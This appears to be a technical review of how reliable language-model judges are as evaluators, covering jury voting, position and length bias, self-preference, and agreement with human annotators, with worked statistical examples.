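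Leaderboards that compare every system with one baseline model can produce a different ranking if the baseline changes. Xu and colleagues instead compared every system with every other and fitted a single strength score to each. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. With this method, adding a twentieth system takes 19 sets of comparisons instead of one, although a tournament that matches systems of similar strength reduces that to five.

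For newer judges, inconsistency within a pair seems to be a bigger problem than cycles. Feng and colleagues paired six answers in every combination, showed each of the 15 pairs in both orders, and counted how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to fit some ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on similar answers, the average was 4.08. Its verdicts conflicted on 25% of the pairs when the order was reversed, and each conflict requires at least one change. These conflicts account for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes, leaving at most 0.33 due to cycles.

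### Separating consistency from agreement with people

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing to tell whether a judge is unreliable or consistently measures something else. Item response theory treats a student's ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from answers to test questions. Here the hidden quantity is the quality of the answer under review, θ, and the model for a judge's score is

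P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β(k))))

The threshold β(k) is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination α controls how sharply that chance rises around the threshold. If α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, an answer of quality 0.5 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4, and an answer of quality 1.5 has an 88% chance.

Choi and colleagues had seven judges score each answer with four versions of the judge prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but all four share the same θ for each answer. The first stage of the test, which needs no human ratings, checks whether answers with the same score vary in estimated quality by about the same amount under every version. It also requires a marginal reliability of at least 0.70, meaning that at least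 70% of the variation in estimated quality is not estimation error. Only judges that pass both checks are then compared with people.

No judge passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed when scoring the relevance of summaries, with a marginal reliability of 0.92, but its quality estimates spanned a range 1.55 times as wide as those based on people's scores. On text tasks, the judges' estimates generally rose with people's scores, so they seem to measure the same thing on a different scale, and recalibration could help. On image tasks, marginal reliability was also high, at 0.80 to 0.96, but correlation with human scores was close to zero, which means the judges were measuring something different from what people scored, and recalibration can't fix that.

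The paper overstates what θ measures by describing it as the answer's genuine quality, because the model infers θ from the judge's own scores. If a judge rewards length under all four versions of the prompt, length becomes part of θ and the reliability figure stays high.

### Why repeated votes share their errors

A majority vote reduces errors that vary from one vote to the next. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and its votes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three votes are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right 89.6% of the time. With five votes, this rises to 94.2%.

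Repeated votes from one judge aren't independent, because whatever misleads it about an item once will usually mislead it again. The beta-binomial model that Yang and colleagues use for juries allows for this by giving each item its own probability q of a correct vote. Across items, q follows a beta distribution whose parameters a and b depend on the average accuracy p and the correlation ρ between votes on the same item:

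a = p × s, b = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429, a is 0.343 and b is 0.086. On an item that the judge gets right with probability q, a majority of three votes is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Over this distribution, the average of q² is 0.752 and the average of q³ is 0.7255, so the majority's accuracy is 3 × 0.752 − 2 × 0.7255 = 0.805. Three votes therefore raise accuracy from 80% to about 80.5%, and an unlimited number would raise it only to about 81%. The second vote is right 94% of the time when the first is right, but only 24% of the time when the first is wrong.

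Yang and colleagues measured the correlation by sampling each judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to be difficult for judges. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Predictions that assumed independence missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while the beta-binomial predictions missed by 0.8. They estimated the correlation from the same votes, which makes the close fit slightly less impressive.

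Their example of a jury that barely improves is Qwen3-1.7B, which judged 46.3% of pairs correctly with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The gain from one vote to five is about eight pairs out of 419 and could be chance. Because this judge started below 50%, a majority of three independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 44%.

Voting amplifies whichever verdict the judge tends towards on each item. If the judge is right 10% of the time on an item, a majority vote of nine independent verdicts will be right about 0.1% of the time. Voting can still help overall when the judge is right more often than not on most of the items where its verdict varies. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had judges check 2,458 specific requirements against research reports and records of coding agents' work, and found that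 majority voting improved reliability with diminishing returns.

### Do different models make a better jury?

A jury of different models should do better if the models make different mistakes, but Yang and colleagues found that their mixed juries also fell short of the accuracy that independent errors would give. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the shortfall with nine models from seven developers. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct label.

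The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n(eff) = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent votes. The jury was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and the roughly 94% expected if the judges' errors had been independent. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different companies.

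Some of these shared errors may be disputes about the label, since many of the items divided the human annotators. But that can't be the main explanation, because the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Two other studies also found little or no gain from combining judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on judging whether answers were correct, the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of three or four judges on seven datasets and found no clear gain over the best single judge on any of them.

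Comparing a jury with the best single judge sets a high standard, because an evaluator needs human labels to identify that judge. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5%, so the jury was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average. Feng and colleagues also found that mixed panels were 2% to 15% less inconsistent than their best member, although greater consistency does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. A mixed jury is therefore a sensible precaution for an evaluator without labels, but one with labels can usually pick a single good judge and save the cost of the others.

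Even a unanimous jury can be wrong fairly often. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

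## What do judges reward besides quality?

Several judges can agree on a wrong verdict because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as an answer's length. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, define a judgment bias as a systematic change in verdicts when such a feature varies but the quality of the answers stays the same. They distinguish this from a judgment error, in which the judge misjudges the quality. For example, a judge makes an error if it accepts "7" as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic, but it shows bias if it rejects that answer and then accepts it once someone adds a citation.

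To apply this definition, evaluators can change one irrelevant feature and count how many verdicts change. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this test in a framework called CALM. Another model, GPT-4o, edits an answer, for example by lengthening it, without changing whether it is correct. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. This rate needs a baseline because judges also change some verdicts when they see the same prompt again. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after an edit and 10% without one, the edit explains little of the 12%.

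CALM covers 12 types of bias. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, also covers 12 and sorts them into four groups. The superficial quality group includes length, citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone and flattery. The context group includes claims about what most people think. The presentation group covers the order of the answers, and the diversity group covers cues about gender or race. The two lists only partly overlap. CALM includes self-preference, which JudgeBiasBench leaves out. CALM also counts overlooking faulty reasoning as a bias, while Zhou and colleagues consider it an error rather than a bias.

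### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever answer appears in a particular place. Evaluators test for it by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

Norman and colleagues ran this test in March and April 2026 on 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs with human preferences, JudgeBench 350 pairs with objectively correct labels, and RewardBench 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. One set of runs compared the judges' verdicts with the labels, another repeated each judgment three to five times in both orders, and a third measured position and length bias on MT-Bench. Every judge received the same prompt, and most reasoning models ran with reasoning off or limited,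 so the results may not hold for other prompts or for judges that reason at length.

Position bias here is |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of verdicts won by the answer in position A when every pair appears in both orders. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table gives results for six of the judges, all of which now have successors. Test-retest reliability measures how well repeated runs agree, corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

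| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

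The flip rates show the size of the position effect more reliably than the position-bias figures do. When the same answer wins in both orders, each position gets one win, so only flipped pairs can give one position more wins than the other. If all of Qwen's flips favoured the same position, that position would win 59.5% of the verdicts, which is a bias of 0.095 above an even 50%. The reported figure is twice that. It would match the flip rate almost exactly if it were the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, and so would the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ties could also explain the mismatch, because they lower both positions' shares.

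Norman and colleagues cite flip rates of 25% to 50% from earlier studies, but their own judges averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench. Better judges probably account for part of the drop. In the jury study by Yang and colleagues, the flip rate on the difficult LLMBar pairs was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax judges, and more accurate judges flipped less (r = −0.957 across eight judges).

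Position seems to settle the verdict mainly when the judge can't tell which answer is better. Most of Norman and colleagues' judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, which is harder, than on MT-Bench. The average flip rate on JudgeBench was 17.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed best with JudgeBench's labels, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

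### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges tested for it, and the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both measures. These results are compatible, although Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. A test-retest run repeats the same prompt with the answers in the same order, so a judge that relies on the order will do so in the same way every time, and the bias appears only when the order changes.

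High repeatability doesn't imply bias either. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third for repeatability and had the lowest flip rate on MT-Bench.

Some flips are also noise, so two judges with the same flip rate may have different problems. Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 both flipped on 18% to 19% of MT-Bench pairs. But Qwen's verdict changed between two identical runs on about 1% of pairs, compared with about 11% for MiniMax, as estimated from how often single runs departed from the majority. Nearly all of Qwen's flips therefore come from the order of the answers, while many of MiniMax's would have happened even if the order had stayed the same. Repeated votes would help with MiniMax's noise but barely change Qwen's flip rate.

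The usual remedy is answer swapping, in which the evaluator judges every pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgements. Randomising the order avoids the extra judgements and puts each system first about half the time. If Qwen picks the first answer in all of the 18.9% of pairs where its verdict flips, a system that always appeared first would win all of those pairs instead of half, adding about 9.5 points to its win rate. Balancing the order removes that advantage, but the verdicts on those pairs still contain no information about quality.

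Asking the judge to be fair is less dependable. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found that, across eight models, judges chose the second of two answers about 61% of the time. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points. With one style of label, telling the judge to avoid position bias increased the preference by more than 5 points.

### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. On MT-Bench, the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. With 2,391 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so none of these values is distinguishable from zero.

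They contrast this with 2023 studies that, by their account, attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to style and length. The gap is larger than it looks because a correlation must be squared to give a share of variance. A correlation of 0.01 explains 0.01% of the variance, while explaining 20% takes a correlation of about 0.45.

Better judges can't easily explain a gap that large, because length bias would have had to almost vanish between the models of 2023 and those of 2024. The judges Norman and colleagues tested include four released in 2024, whose correlations were also tiny: 0.010 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.008 for Mixtral 8x22B, 0.003 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B.

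Yang and colleagues, also in 2026, got a very different result from a padding test. They added a fixed string of harmless, generic text to answers in LLMBar and measured how the verdicts changed. The rate of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, including MiniMax M2.7, for which Norman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.0004. The same model appears free of length bias in one study and noticeably affected by it in the other, so the difference must come from the measure, the prompt or the test items.

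The results most likely differ because they measure the effect of length differently. A correlation describes how verdicts vary with the natural lengths of finished answers, where extra length may bring useful detail, repetition or both. Padding adds only useless words. A judge that rewarded useful detail in some pairs and punished rambling in others could show a correlation near zero and still be swayed by padding in close cases. Many LLMBar pairs also include a worse answer designed to look attractive, which may make judges easier to sway.

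Both results have weaknesses. Yang and colleagues don't state whether their rate counts every changed verdict or only changes in favour of the padded answer. For the MiniMax judges, the rate is about the same as the position flip rate, so it may partly reflect verdicts that any small change would flip.

Norman and colleagues' correlations with length are suspiciously small. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that surface features alone predict most of MT-Bench's human votes, so even an unbiased judge's verdicts should probably correlate somewhat with length. Recording the winner by position but the length difference in the original order would produce near-zero values, because results from the two orders would cancel out. Nothing in Norman and colleagues' paper shows that this happened, but it would be worth checking.

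Better judges probably explain some of the decline since 2023, because the stronger judges had a much lower rate in the padding test. Neither study varied the judge prompt enough to show how much it matters. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single prompt, yet they advise evaluators using standard pairwise prompts to stop treating length as a leading concern, which is premature given the padding test.

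A correlation between length and score isn't necessarily a bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that nine judges gave longer answers higher scores, but that the association effectively disappeared once the analysis accounted for human scores. The judges' scores rose with length about as much as people's did. Either the longer answers were better, or people and judges share a bias toward length.

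The standard remedy, length control, became popular in 2024 with a revised version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to instructions. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and then predicts what they would have been had the answers been equally long. In simplified form, the model is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + φ × tanh(d))))

Here q is the quality gap between the systems, d is the standardised difference in length, and φ is the judge's sensitivity to length. The tanh function keeps extreme length differences from dominating. If q is 0.2 and the length term is 0.4, system A wins 64.6% of the time. Setting d to zero lowers its win rate to 55.0%. But if A's answers were longer because they contained more useful detail, the correction removes credit A deserved.

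### Authority, majority opinion and other cues

To test for authority bias, Ye and colleagues had a model invent a plausible book reference and attach it to the worse answer. To test for bandwagon bias, they left both answers unchanged and told the judge in its instructions that 90% of people preferred one of them. They ran each test on 150 pairs, enough to detect large effects but not small ones. If 10% of verdicts change, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points.

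JudgeBiasBench starts with 500 human-labelled pairs for each type of bias and uses a strong model to discard any pair in which the edit might have changed which answer is better. It counts only verdicts that were correct before the edit, so that a judge's ordinary mistakes don't count as bias. However, a correct verdict can only stay correct or become wrong, so random reversals will look like bias unless the evaluator also reruns the judge on the unedited pairs.

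Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges this way, including some that output only a score, and found that susceptibility varied substantially among them. Judges also mark down expressions of uncertainty where people do not, according to the literature review in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026).

A real citation is evidence, but a judge that can't look up sources can't always distinguish it from an invented one. Giving a citation some weight is reasonable when the judge can't check the claim. It is a clear bias only when the judge can work out the answer without the citation, as in JudgeBiasBench's example of an invented reference work that supports the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

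Evaluators can remove some cues before judging by hiding the names of the systems and leaving popularity claims and other people's verdicts out of the judge prompt. Cues inside the answer are harder to remove without altering what the judge is meant to assess. Zhou and colleagues instead trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had the misleading cue, which reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' general ability. Evaluators who rent a judge from a provider can't train it this way.

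### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good ones. It is hard to isolate because researchers can't change who wrote an answer while keeping the answer the same. They can change the label, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that naming the judge or another model as the author biases verdicts in both directions. But most evaluations hide the author, and a judge that picks its own anonymous answers 70% of the time may be biased or may write better answers.

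Tasks with checkable answers help to separate a judge's bias towards its own answers from real differences in quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

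Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose Qwen's answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and Qwen picks it in all 96. If Qwen also picks its own answer in 86% of the other four pairs, about 3.4 of its 99.4 choices in its own favour are mistaken. A strong judge's self-preference can therefore be mostly deserved and still do harm when its own answer is wrong.

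Chen, Wei and colleagues call those cases harmful self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a different reading. A judge that failed a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge voted for that too. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

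excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

In reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. For most judges and tasks, the apparent favouritism therefore came mostly from an inability to judge hard questions.

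Results vary widely around the average, depending on the model and task. On the factual questions of MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance of winning, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On mathematics, it gave its own wrong answers a slightly lower chance than other models'. GPT-4 favoured other models' weaker news summaries over its own by almost 18 points. The larger Qwen2.5 models still clearly favoured their own weaker answers on several tasks, although some of those results rest on only 20 to 70 questions.

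On open-ended tasks there is no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgment from the score that a judge gives itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used people's scores for 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges. In outline, their regression is

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from the same family)

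If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero, a judge gives an answer that people rate 0.5 a score of 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. In the real data, γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were only around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores were above 0.90, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size as the effects.

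These estimates depend on the reliability of the human scores, and the raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. When quality is measured with noise, a regression underestimates its effect on the judge's score, and γ can absorb some of that effect. The estimates stayed similar when scores from unrelated models replaced the human ones, which is reassuring, but those models may share biases.

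Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. When both answers came from other models, it chose a designated answer both times in 43.4% of pairs. Its self-preference score was the difference, +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score was −0.229. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

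The claim that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for style doesn't hold. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so whatever style the judge prefers, the baseline is about half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer after the order is swapped. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and writes them would get a positive score even if it couldn't recognise its own work. The paired answers may also differ in quality, since the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer.

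The evidence therefore supports a modest self-preference in some judges and the opposite in others. It does not establish whether judges recognise their own writing or just favour its style. That distinction matters for research on self-knowledge in models, but less for a leaderboard, where either cause gives the same system an undeserved advantage.

Changes to the judging procedure help only partly. Yang, Hu and colleagues had the more biased judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority result, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with Roytburg and colleagues' baseline the benefit was inconsistent, and the Qwen models' self-preference seemed to increase. Using a judge from a developer with no system in the comparison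 is safer. Switching to another model from the same family doesn't solve the problem, because the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families as well as themselves.

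## How far do judges agree with people, and what if people disagree?

Swapping or padding answers can reveal a judge's bias, but not how often its verdicts are right. To measure that, evaluators collect human labels for a sample of items, usually from several people per item, and take the majority label for each. The share of items on which the judge gives the same label is called raw agreement, or exact match.

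Judges with the same raw agreement can make very different errors. Suppose people pass 70 of a chatbot's 100 answers and a judge disagrees with them on 15, so agreement is 85%. If the judge passes 8 answers that people failed and fails 7 that they passed, the chatbot scores 71. If all 15 are answers that people failed and the judge passed, the chatbot scores 85.

Agreement also depends on how hard the items are. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of the pairs from models of similar strength, and on nearly all of the pairs from models of very different strength. A judge that agrees with people on lopsided comparisons may agree much less on the close ones that decide a leaderboard's order.

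### Raw agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues computed exact match and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, exact match was higher than kappa by 34 to 41 points, counting a kappa of 0.01 as one point. The gaps were smaller on JudgeBench (8 to 39 points) and RewardBench (6 to 21). The table gives averages over the 21 judges. Its last column shows what the gap would be if every item had one of two equally common labels.

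| Benchmark | Exact match | Kappa | Gap in points | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 0.44 | 38.6 | 16.9 |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 0.55 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 0.81 | 10.2 | 8.8 |

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 2 × raw agreement − 1. The gap between raw agreement and kappa then equals the share of items on which the judge and the label differ. That share accounts for most of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, and the gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because the judges make fewer mistakes there. On MT-Bench, the share accounts for less than half of the gap.

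Balanced labels keep chance agreement low, yet Norman and colleagues cite them as the reason for the large gap between exact match and kappa on MT-Bench. They put chance agreement at about one third, for the three labels A, B and tie. At that level, the exact match of 0.849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, their best judge on MT-Bench, would give a kappa of 0.77. They report a kappa of 0.511, which would require chance agreement of 0.69.

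Ties are a better explanation for the gap, because exact match leaves them out. Norman and colleagues never state whether kappa does too, but a chance agreement of one third makes sense only if kappa includes them. In that case, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to agreement on 67% of all pairs. Including ties would account for about half of the gap, lowering Gemini's agreement from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance would account for the other half, lowering it to 51%.

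The original MT-Bench results support this reading. GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. That is 36 points below its 85% agreement without ties and well within Norman and colleagues' range. Their judge rankings also fit. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth by exact match and 13th by kappa, which would be odd if both measures used the same pairs but could easily happen if it handles ties worse than the other judges do.

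Assuming a third of the labels are ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched only about 32% of them, no better than chance, but chose the right side in 85% of the other pairs. This weakness is acceptable if an evaluator only wants to know which of two systems is better, but not if they want to know whether the two are equally good. Norman and colleagues are right to recommend reporting kappa, but comparing kappa with raw agreement is informative only when both cover the same items.

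A judge's agreement on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where it matched 66% of labels (chance is 50%). MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. MT-Bench's labels record preferences and JudgeBench's record correctness, so the two benchmarks test different skills. Some of the difference in rankings is noise, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51 and many neighbouring judges are too close to rank reliably.

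### How well people agree with one another

The judges in Norman and colleagues' study, with a kappa of about 0.5, agree with people about as well as people agree with one another on the same task. In the original MT-Bench study, two human voters agreed on 63% of pairs with ties included, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured agreement among three experts on 120 MT-Bench comparisons and got 0.49 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters.

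A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, even though agreement between people is often called the human ceiling. Suppose that each pair of answers has one better answer and that each person picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, while a judge that was always right would agree with each person on 80%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people was 85%, against 81% between people. This is compatible with GPT-4 being a better judge than people are, but also with it sharing their biases.

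Yang and colleagues calculated ceilings for human agreement on two datasets by comparing each annotator with the rest. On PandaLM, a set of paired answers to general instructions, the best LLM judge reached a kappa of 0.753, below the human ceiling of 0.920. On Judge's Verdict, where raters grade answers to technical questions on a three-level scale, the best judge reached 0.620, above the human ceiling of 0.562.

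In the PandaLM result, the judge did fall short of people, on items where people nearly always agreed. Yang and colleagues had removed the pairs that most annotators called a tie, which probably raised both figures. The Judge's Verdict result is weaker evidence that a judge can beat people. It rests on 200 examples, so each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.05, nearly as large as the difference of 0.058. The best judge also matched only 68.0% of labels exactly, which seems too low for an ordinary kappa of 0.620 on three levels, so this kappa may give partial credit for near misses or use a different set of labels.

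Agreement between people can be low because some annotators are careless, some items are hard, or some items have more than one reasonable verdict. When a person's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's verdict and explanation. People called the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. A fluent explanation may have swayed some of them, but in many cases they accepted GPT-4's verdict as reasonable and still preferred their own.

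### When more than one rating is defensible

A majority vote hides disagreement between people. If two of three people call a comment toxic, it gets the same label as if all three had, and a judge that answers "not toxic" is marked wrong either way. Recording the share of votes preserves the split, but it doesn't show whether someone found both answers defensible and picked one because the form required it.

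*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines rating indeterminacy as when a rater, human or model, considers more than one rating correct. This can happen because the item lacks context, such as who is speaking to whom, or because the instructions don't fully define a term like "toxic". In a forced-choice task, the rater must still pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every option that could reasonably apply.

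For a yes-or-no question, this equation links the two formats:

P(yes is acceptable) = P(yes chosen) + β × P(no chosen)

Here β is the probability that a rater who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes". Forced-choice votes don't reveal β, so if 40% of raters choose "yes", the share who find "yes" acceptable could be anything from 40% to 100%.

Suppose 40% of people call a comment toxic when they have to choose, and 30% of the rest would also find "toxic" acceptable (β = 0.3). Then 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 58% of people find "toxic" acceptable. Judge A, sampled many times, also chooses "toxic" 40% of the time, but its β is zero, so it finds "toxic" acceptable only 40% of the time. Judge B chooses "toxic" 30% of the time and has a β of 0.4, so it finds "toxic" acceptable 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 58% of the time. On forced choices, A matches people perfectly and B is 10 points off. But if a moderator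 removes every comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, the comment would be removed based on either people's ratings or B's, but kept based on A's.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. They sampled each judge ten times per item in both formats and found that β varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 on fluency alone. They then chose the best judge by each of several measures of agreement and tested how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets.

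An earlier version gives an example with eight judges from 2024 or earlier. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets and seventh by forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choices, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

These rankings depend on assumed values of β for people. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had no human response sets to compare with. They took the values from the range they had measured in the judges and used one value for all the items in a task. The results show that relying on forced choices can lead to picking the wrong judge, and the equation shows why. How often this happens with real annotators is still unknown.

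The easiest remedy is to rewrite the task to specify what raters should do when two options seem right, for example by adding a "maybe" option for that case. If that isn't possible, evaluators can collect response sets and compare how often people and the judge find each option acceptable. Response sets take people more effort, but about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate β and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. For existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of human votes with the distribution of the judge's repeated votes. In their simulations, this worked nearly as well as response sets until β reached 0.2 to 0.3, whereas majority labels did worse even at low values of β.

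### Can a judge replace an annotator?

No fixed level of agreement shows that a judge is good enough, because agreement among people varies so much between tasks. Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, which instead compares the judge with the people it would replace. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The evaluator sets aside one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. Let ρ(judge) be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they do equally well count towards both. The judge wins against this annotator if a t-test supports the claim that

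ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε

The margin ε favours the judge because it is cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The evaluator repeats the comparison for every annotator, corrects for multiple testing, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than an expert on 20, equally well on 55 and worse on 25. ρ(judge) is 0.75 and ρ(person) is 0.80. With ε at 0.2, the t-statistic is −2.2 and the p-value is about 0.01, so the judge wins before correction for multiple tests. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and the judge doesn't win. The result can depend on how much accuracy the evaluator will give up for a lower cost. A judge can also win while doing somewhat worse than the expert.

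Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. On the tenth, MT-Bench, none did, and with the basic prompt no model beat any of the three experts. That doesn't prove the models were worse than the experts, because each item had only about two human labels. Setting one expert aside usually left a single label to measure agreement against, and results that noisy are rarely significant.

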